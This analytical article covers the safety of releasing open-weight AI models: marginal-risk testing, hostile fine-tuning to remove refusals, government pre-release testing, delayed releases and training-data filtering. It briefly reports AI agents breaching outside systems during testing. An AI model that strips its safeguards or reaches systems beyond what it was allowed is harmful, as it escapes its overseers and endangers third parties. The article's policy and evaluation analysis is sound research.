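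Thinking Machines also disclosed that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play or phrased indirectly. It recommended that developers building on the model add separate filters such as Llama Guard.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found Inkling's card much shorter than he had come to expect from US AI labs. More was published about gpt-oss. OpenAI published its biology test results alongside scores for experts and rival models, and METR separately described the review. Readers of Inkling's card have to take its conclusion about weapons and hacking largely on trust.

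In November 2026 the company launched a stronger model, Inkling 2 Small, with closed weights. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing finished. Testing first is right because publishing weights is irreversible, but the company showed that it expected the model to pass by naming the week in advance.

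### The ratchet objection

If each developer measures its model against the latest open release, danger can rise a long way without any model failing a test. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 5 points. After six releases that each add 5 points, the score is 70, yet every developer can truthfully report a small increase. If serious harm becomes likely at 60, the fourth release passes despite reaching that level.

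Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their margins of error were several percentage points wide, so a real increase could look like no change. They also raise the ratchet problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

The baseline for judging marginal risk changed even during the gpt-oss assessment. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI cited their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models in biology. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen within weeks because other open models had improved, although gpt-oss itself was no less capable.

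By July 2026 the baseline was much higher. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 24 on Artificial Analysis' general capability index and Inkling scored 41, still behind the best Chinese open models. A model could by then be much more capable than gpt-oss-120b without standing out. The index does not measure dangerous ability, so these scores don't show that the danger rose by the same amount.

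The usual defence of marginal testing is that one developer can't undo another's release. In the example, an attacker who can't get the model scoring 70 will use the one scoring 65, so withholding the sixth model deprives everyone of its benefits and prevents only five points of added danger. That reasoning is sound for a single decision, but every developer in the sequence can use it, including the one whose model crosses the threshold.

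A fixed limit alongside the marginal test would break the sequence. OpenAI's test of whether a model reaches the High level sets such a limit, because the definition of High does not depend on what other open models can do. However, OpenAI has not published the threshold, so outsiders can't check that it stays fixed.

Thinking Machines agrees that it is "important but not sufficient" to show that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is useful because a model can be easier to misuse than its rivals without being more capable. But the company still concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. That baseline rises with each release, so the level of risk treated as acceptable can still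 rise with it.

Thinking Machines gives a better answer when it argues that developers should also judge whether society is ready for a model. They could widen access in steps as defences improve and hold a model back until the evidence supports releasing it. If defences improve as fast as open models do, a model that scores 70 in a few years may be no more dangerous than one that scores 40 today. But someone would have to measure those defences, and the company admits that it has not worked out the whole approach.

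### What the developer's best attack leaves untested

A developer's own attack gives only a lower bound on the harm that is possible, because someone else may find a more effective attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training data was small and incomplete, that their tools were fairly basic, and that they did not try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers can also keep working on the same weights for years, using methods that did not exist when the developer ran its test.

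OpenAI assumed a well-funded attacker, but some developers could have more money. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes its version for others to build on. OpenAI treated this case as outside the study's scope, although people who download the start-up's version would get its improvements without needing the money or skill to make them.

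The benchmarks also only approximate real attacks. Meta's experiments in 2024 measured whether a model helped people, but Meta did not report any hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned its model for harm but did not measure how much the altered model helped people. Comparing novices who use the altered model with a control group would measure this more directly, although such a study would be slower and need strict security.

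Results also depend on the developer's skill and resources. A company with less computing power, weaker training methods or no biology experts will draw less capability out of the same model, making it look safer. A report of worst-case fine-tuning therefore means little unless it also describes the effort involved and how much the model's scores rose. Outsiders could do some of this work. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's fine-tuning service for research on open-weight safety, including better ways to measure and forecast risk.

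## Access for government testers

Government testers can draw on experts from security and health agencies. When the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's closed model o1 in late 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. But the US government has not named any open-weight model in its announcements of testing agreements. The US, UK and Singapore did not jointly test Llama 3.1 405B until months after Meta published the weights.

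### Llama 3.1 405B before and after release

There appears to be no public record of a US or UK government body having access to Llama 3.1 405B before 23 July 2024. Meta described the checks it ran itself and said it also worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, on common definitions, threat models and evaluations. That work did not require Meta to share a model.

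The dates also make formal US access unlikely. The US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, five weeks after the Llama release, and NIST described them as the first of their kind. An informal or confidential test is still possible, even if the company never mentioned one. Google and other companies promised at a 2024 summit to disclose whether government institutes had helped test their models. A year later, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

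The three institutes ran their joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They were preparing for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies. The institutes needed no access agreement with Meta because the weights were public.

The network wanted to learn how several governments could test one model together and compare their results. Its report, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, states that the exercise was not meant to produce new findings about safety. The teams used three public benchmarks:

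- GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems.
- SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage cannot answer, to see whether the model makes something up.
- MMMLU tests the model in 14 languages. Only the US team ran it.

None of these tests measures whether a model helps with weapons or hacking. The network also acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to reveal differences between leading models.

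| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 96.2% (89.9% before correction) | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives).

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the model's final answer differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Fixing these differences eliminated about 60% of the errors Singapore had originally counted.

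The teams deliberately varied their methods on SQuAD 2.0. The US team spent extra time improving its prompts, gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. The other two gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The US score was more than nine points above the UK's.

Differences of this size would matter in a test for dangerous abilities. The three-point gap in hacking between OpenAI's altered gpt-oss and o3 is about half the points Singapore lost because of technical settings. The SQuAD results suggest that a tester who writes quick prompts may find much less ability than a patient attacker would. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would make such problems easier to spot.

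On MMMLU, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US team had written its reasoning examples in English, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the US access agreements cover

Under the August 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic would each give the US institute access to "major new models" before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks and, with its UK counterpart, suggest safety improvements.

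US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before it released the model on 5 December 2024, then published a report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on 18 December. The US team reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The UK team used different challenges and reported that o1 solved 36% at the "apprentice" level, compared with 46% for the best comparison model. The UK team did not publish its biology results. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time, and the version they received had trouble using tools.

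In May 2026 the US institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These also cover joint research and testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes national-security testing in more detail than the 2024 announcement did: developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The earlier deals with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

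To test an open-weight model's worst case, CAISI would also have to fine-tune the model or ask the developer for a version trained to be dangerous, and the announcement mentions neither.

Neither announcement explicitly includes or excludes open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi could therefore fall under the agreements, but the announcements do not oblige the companies to submit them. Whether these models are covered may depend on what counts as a "major" or "frontier" model. That wording fits gpt-oss better than the smaller Gemma and Phi models, which are further from the frontier. The three reviewers OpenAI named for its hostile fine-tuning study of gpt-oss were private, so that review is not evidence of government access. The four outside organisations that tested Inkling before release were also private. Neither announcement names Meta, NVIDIA or Thinking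 Machines, all of which publish large open-weight models.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The announcement does not list the models, and the total may include tests done after release. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the government had not disclosed the details of the agreements or the benchmarks it would use. NIST shared a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, but DeepSeek had already released that model.

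CAISI later stopped publishing its reports, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press. In November it had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. CAISI may have tested an open-weight model before release without telling the public.

The UK institute has more money, but it also depends on developers to volunteer their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute in this position "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the institute had tested an earlier Anthropic model in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra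 only days before, so the refusal may have been a one-off. These models were all closed, so a test after release could still lead to a fix.

### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how it should work:

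1. The government develops a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for concern. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask whether its model qualifies.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure before the model is widely available.

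The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Its threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The order does not exclude open-weight models, but officials excluded them in the framework they presented on 4 August to companies including Meta, NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported this in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, citing two people familiar with the discussions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It also states that it does not restrict open models after release.

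During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. That would make the tests more relevant to a hosted product but leave less time to act on the results.

Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so these details come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The exclusion was also tentative. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the meeting they were considering extending the scheme to open-weight models. Xinhua relayed that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

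### Why the White House left out open models

Administration officials wanted to encourage American open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said such models had a "tremendous role" and warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. His warning is an argument against binding rules, but not against giving a developer such as Meta the option of a voluntary test.

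Another argument is that the scheme could not reach the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The article also cites an unnamed source who said the framework relied on companies wanting the government's favor, which would not motivate Chinese developers. This is a good reason to expect little from the scheme in China, but it doesn't apply to Meta and NVIDIA, which had sent staff to the meeting.

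Before release, an open-weight model sits on the developer's servers like any other model, and the government can examine it under the same security rules. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so the same checks would create paperwork without giving equal protection. The models do differ after release, but that is a reason to add a test of altered weights, which would make the review more demanding.

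The case for exempting open models from government testing is stronger for those well behind the best closed models. The government has few testers, and examining the leading closed models gives it some warning of what open models may soon be able to do. This argument does not apply to the leading open models.

Meta's Muse Spark models show the problem with a definition based on closed weights. In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 had accidentally gained internet access after an outside testing company misconfigured the exercise. Under the August definition, a hosted Muse Spark could qualify for government review if officials considered it state of the art, but Muse Spark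 Open, the downloadable version Meta released in October, could not qualify however capable it was.

Critics also feared that the exemption would help Chinese competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and that the administration seemed more worried about a few closed US companies dominating AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the framework could help Chinese open-model companies. It is uncertain how much it would help them, since the review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days.

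Reuters reported that five Democratic senators wanted Congress to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on US systems while Chinese alternatives appeared cheaper and more predictable. Amodei went further and called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticised the secrecy, telling The Morning Dispatch (*The new secret White House AI rulebook*) that the public would not know if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities. By September, organisations on the left and right had jointly asked the White House to publish the framework. Companies that officials had not invited to the August meetings could not read the rules either. A smaller open-weight developer that wanted a government test could still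 approach CAISI, but would have to negotiate its own access.

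## Delaying or staging the release of weights

Developers can also delay a release without waiting for a government tester. Between July 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the French developer Mistral each released a model's weights two to four weeks after a public announcement. OpenAI and Z.AI gave safety as the reason for the wait, while Mistral used the time both to test its model for safety and to make it more capable. Only OpenAI reported in detail what a deliberately altered version of its model could do.

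### What waiting can and cannot do

The most obvious reason to delay a release is to finish testing. This helps only if a bad result could still stop or change the release, so a company that promises a release date in advance gives up some of the benefit.

A developer can also make the model harder to misuse through extra refusal training. Every downloaded copy includes that training, though users can remove it by fine-tuning. Better filters on the developer's own service, however, don't protect downloaded copies.

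Z.AI and Mistral staged their releases by offering hosted access first, which gave them a chance to learn from misuse while they could still change the model.

If a model is good at hacking, defenders can use a delay in releasing its weights to find and fix flaws in important software. Those fixes keep working even if an attacker later removes all the model's safeguards, which makes patching the most durable benefit of a delay. However, patching covers only flaws that someone has found, and only on machines whose owners install the update.

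Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so a two-week delay only postpones misuse by two weeks unless the model or the world's defences improve in that time. Waiting can also make a model look safer when neither has improved, as it did for gpt-oss when rival open models caught up.

### gpt-oss: from July to August 2025

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the planned early-summer release for research reasons. By July the company was ready to launch within a week, but on 11 July (US time) Altman announced a second delay. "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," he wrote, as quoted in Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*.

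Altman added that he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said the company was being careful because "this one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later as it does with hosted ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted both men.

OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, 25 days after the second announcement and about three weeks later than the launch week it had originally planned.

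OpenAI did at least some of the hostile fine-tuning study during the delay, because it compared its altered model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out on 25 July. But the study had probably begun earlier. OpenAI says the assessment was already under way when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, another of the comparison models, on the day of Altman's post. The delay therefore seems to have given OpenAI time to finish and extend tests it had already started.

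The timing also fits the outside review. OpenAI allowed 14 business days for acting on the review's recommendations, and 17 weekdays passed between the announcement and the release. This is suggestive, but it does not prove that the review caused the delay or took place entirely in that period.

Altman did not explain what had prompted the extra tests. An early result may have worried OpenAI, or the company may have scheduled the launch before the safety work was complete. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison between the model it nearly released in July and the one it released in August, so it is unclear whether the weights changed. Its published results show that it did serious safety work before release, but not what the extra weeks contributed.

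### GLM-5.3: from 14 to 28 August 2026

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 through its own subscription and API but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had found the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two more weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes an "emergent cyber capability" that developed faster than the company expected. The word "emergent" is a little misleading, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, in which Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was how much the model also improved at turning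 those vulnerabilities into working attacks.

Z.AI published results on three tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm they are real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether a model can build attacks that use such flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
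| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours / 6 hours (of 869) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 36 / 70 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym is weak evidence that it outperforms Claude Fable 5. Z.AI ran the test once on 1,507 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, more than GLM-5.3's lead. Its gains over its predecessor on the other two tests are much too large to attribute to sampling error. It more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and solved over three times as many ExploitGym tasks, though it was still far behind the two closed models.

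CNA reported at launch that nobody had independently verified these figures, and it attributed the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, a restricted version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. Z.AI adjusted the hours on ExploitGym for each model's speed. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, points out that Z.AI's notes on ExploitGym do not list the Anthropic and OpenAI models among those Z.AI tested itself.

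In a later comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 36% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index and Kimi K3 scored 41%, according to figures that Mistral published in October. This makes GLM-5.3's lead over other open models less certain. It does not refute Z.AI's results, because the index rewards repairing flaws as well as finding and reproducing them, and a model can lose points by refusing a task.

#### The vulnerabilities Z.AI found

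Z.AI also used its models to search for unknown flaws in real software. Working with security teams in China, it counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects after experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* put 1,097 of them at medium to high severity. Axios described more than 1,000, probably the same group, as critical or high. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

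By launch, Z.AI had publicly disclosed 53 of these flaws. According to news.baeke.info (2026), the other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning Z.AI was keeping the details secret to give the projects time to respond.

Two weeks was far too short to clear this backlog, since the projects would have had to fix about 170 flaws a day before the weights came out. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix one. Some projects may have fixed theirs quietly, so the embargo figure may overstate the number still open. But anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 on 28 August could use it to search the same projects for any flaws that remained.

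The fixed two-week wait was better suited to safety testing than to patching. If patching had been the main purpose, Z.AI could have tied the release to it, for example by waiting until open-source projects had fixed the most serious flaws. It did offer to scan projects for their maintainers, which will keep helping after the release.

#### Did the model change?

Z.AI published the weights on 28 August according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), or on 25 August according to noze. Either way, Z.AI roughly kept to its schedule.

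There is little evidence of what the delay changed. CNA reported at launch that Z.AI had already added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Z.AI also restricted the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, but acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used the weights.

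The cyber scores on the model card match those from launch. At least one other score on the card, for software engineering, is dated 14 August, so Z.AI may have copied its launch results onto the card without testing the final weights again. The scores could also match because Z.AI added refusal training that left the model's skills intact, but they are not evidence that Z.AI made the model less capable at hacking. The card includes no safety results from before or after the delay.

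Mistral later found that GLM-5.3 refused 87% of malicious cyber requests. There is no such figure for the version that Z.AI launched on 14 August, so the result can't show whether two weeks of hardening helped. Cornelißen also concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

#### A licence with a security review

GLM-5.3's licence is close to the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but it adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service, and whose corporate group had revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. Z.AI decides what the review covers. As noze explains, the condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a specific feature of their own products or merely pass requests to another host.

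This condition is a weak safeguard against misuse. It applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and can monitor their customers, but not to small hosts or private users. Criminals would ignore it anyway. It may be more useful to Z.AI commercially, since it gives the company some control over its most powerful competitors in selling access to GLM-5.3.

At about the same time, Z.AI released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence, without the full model's security condition. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. In Mistral's figures, Flash also scored higher than the full model on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, at 50%.

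#### How much the release added

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning could be right even though OpenAI competes with Z.AI and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers a month earlier.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites a joint US and UK evaluation in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on a target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 tasks on average. The result may not apply to GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests.

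Cornelißen argues that the release of GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines imply, because even a heavily compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid about $20 for hosted access. This is right about cost, but as Cornelißen also notes, Z.AI can't control a private copy. Attackers can also rent the hardware.

### Mistral Large 4: from 6 to 29 October 2026

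On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Mistral wrote that until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model in realistic settings, using a version with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

That comes closer to a worst-case test than using the ordinary version would. Mistral said the model was still improving and promised more technical details before the release, but it did not present the tests as the reason for waiting.

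Mistral released the weights on 29 October, 23 days after the preview, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The released weights differed from the preview model's because Mistral had continued training for three weeks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral also claimed large improvements in defensive cybersecurity.

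Partners who started safety tests at the beginning of October were testing a weaker model than the one Mistral released to the public. Their findings may not hold for the final weights unless Mistral gave them the improved version in time to retest.

Mistral published one comparison of the preview and final versions. On cyber-related prompts from three public tests, the preview refused 95% of malicious requests on average and the final model refused 96.6%. Mistral reported that the final model's rate was the highest among the open models it measured, ahead of 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The change is small, and the comparison covers only refusals, which users can train away. Mistral warned that the safeguards on its own service do not automatically come with a self-hosted copy, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the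 Russian technology site iXBT.

Mistral acknowledged that attackers could misuse some of the model's abilities, and it withheld a version specialised in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* reported that selected partners can use that version if they pass checks and accept contractual commitments. Withholding it is a reasonable precaution, but a skilled team could fine-tune the public weights for the same purpose.

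It is also unclear how much of Mistral's safety work was voluntary, because EU law has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, and news.at could not tell from Mistral's documents whether Mistral Large 4 is in that group.

### Whether "safety" covers other reasons

The table compares these three cases with Inkling-Small, whose weights Thinking Machines held back in July 2026 until it had finished testing.

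| Model | Announcement | Weights | Stated reason | Work done | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 11 July 2025 (second postponement) | 5 August 2025, after 25 days | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas | Hostile fine-tuning and outside review, at least partly in this period | Biology and hacking scores for the altered model, and an account of the review |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July 2026 | 30 July 2026, after 15 days | Unfinished safety tests | Completion of the tests | Refusal scores, and a general conclusion about dangerous abilities |
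| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026, after 14 days | Cyber skills grew faster than expected | Safety evaluation and hardening, according to Z.AI | Capability scores and a count of vulnerabilities found |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026, after 23 days | No safety reason for the wait | Red-teaming by partners and three weeks of further training | Capability scores, and refusal rates before and after |

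A company has reasons to call an ordinary delay a safety measure. Doing so sounds more responsible than admitting that the model is late, and warning that a model is dangerously capable also promotes it.

OpenAI's safety work is enough to explain why it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025. Altman had openly given a research reason for the June delay, so he had little need to invent a safety reason a month later. OpenAI also set no new release date and then published the results of expensive safety tests. It did have a commercial motive to improve the model, and could have done so in the same weeks. Kimi K2 had just come out, and Phillips saw the postponement as a sign of how hard OpenAI found it to keep pace with Chinese open models.

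There is stronger reason to suspect a commercial motive for the delay with GLM-5.3. Z.AI was already selling access for $18 to $168 a month, and while it kept the weights, no other company could host the model and undercut it. It also announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) described the plan to release the weights within two weeks like an ordinary product schedule.

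However, Z.AI could have sold hosted access first without giving a safety reason, as Mistral did in October. Drawing attention to the model's hacking ability also invited critics to ask why Z.AI was releasing the weights at all. Its account is believable, but the published evidence is about equally consistent with a short, sincere precaution and with an already planned launch presented as a safety measure.

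Mistral disclosed the extra training, which makes it easier to assess the suspicion about why it delayed the release. The weeks between preview and release served technical and commercial purposes as well as safety ones. This is acceptable if the developer tests the version it releases.

Developers could remove much of the doubt by running the same safety tests on the announced model and the released one, publishing both sets of results, and stating publicly beforehand which result would stop the release. Mistral published such a comparison, but only for refusals. OpenAI kept its biology thresholds private, so it did not meet the last condition.

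## Removing dangerous capabilities or withholding the weights

Besides delaying a release, a developer can limit a model's capabilities or keep its weights private. In October and November 2026, two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Tencent, tried to limit their models' capabilities by removing material on hacking from the training data. A third, Alibaba, did the same and also kept the weights of its new flagship model private. Attackers were already using Chinese models by then. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson.

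The most thorough experiment on filtering tested small models' knowledge of biology. Moonshot's own figures suggest that filtering is much less effective at removing a skill such as hacking.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal

Developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. By then it has learned from a vast number of documents, some of them dangerous, and refusal training leaves most of that knowledge in place. A little more fine-tuning removes the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that compares refusal training to a "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

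With filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject from the data before training the model. An attacker who later removes the refusals gets a model that no longer refuses but lacks the information to answer, so the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

"Unlearning" methods are meant to achieve the same result as filtering, but in a finished model. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues used it as their main comparison for filtering.

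### The Deep Ignorance experiment

A team from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. It trained one on the full data and the others on filtered versions.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the main stage of training, the team removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the final stage, the team again removed all flagged documents for one filtered model. For another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents, and those it judged harmless were kept. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

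The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazard-related biology that Meta later used for Muse Glimmer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed the questions that models could guess, and built a second version in which the model never saw the four options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

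The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the biology knowledge in the filtered models. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

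The main weakness of filtering was that filtered models could answer the questions well once the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract. Circuit breaking resisted this attack, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could simply read it. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can combine many difficult papers for a beginner.

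The fine-tuning attack also took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a well-funded group could train for thousands of times longer. The experiment therefore shows that filtering makes an attack harder, but not how much harder. The models were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, while Kimi K3 scored 89% in Meta's comparison. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knows. The questions also test only facts, not laboratory skill or the use of tools.

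Several large developers had mentioned filtering their data by 2025, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published one measurement of the result. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 dates the release to 5 November, probably because of the time difference.

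The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot noticed hacking material and vulnerability-research tasks had ended up in both its reinforcement learning and its mid-training, a late stage in which developers feed the model selected text. Moonshot removed this material from both stages and kept general coding.

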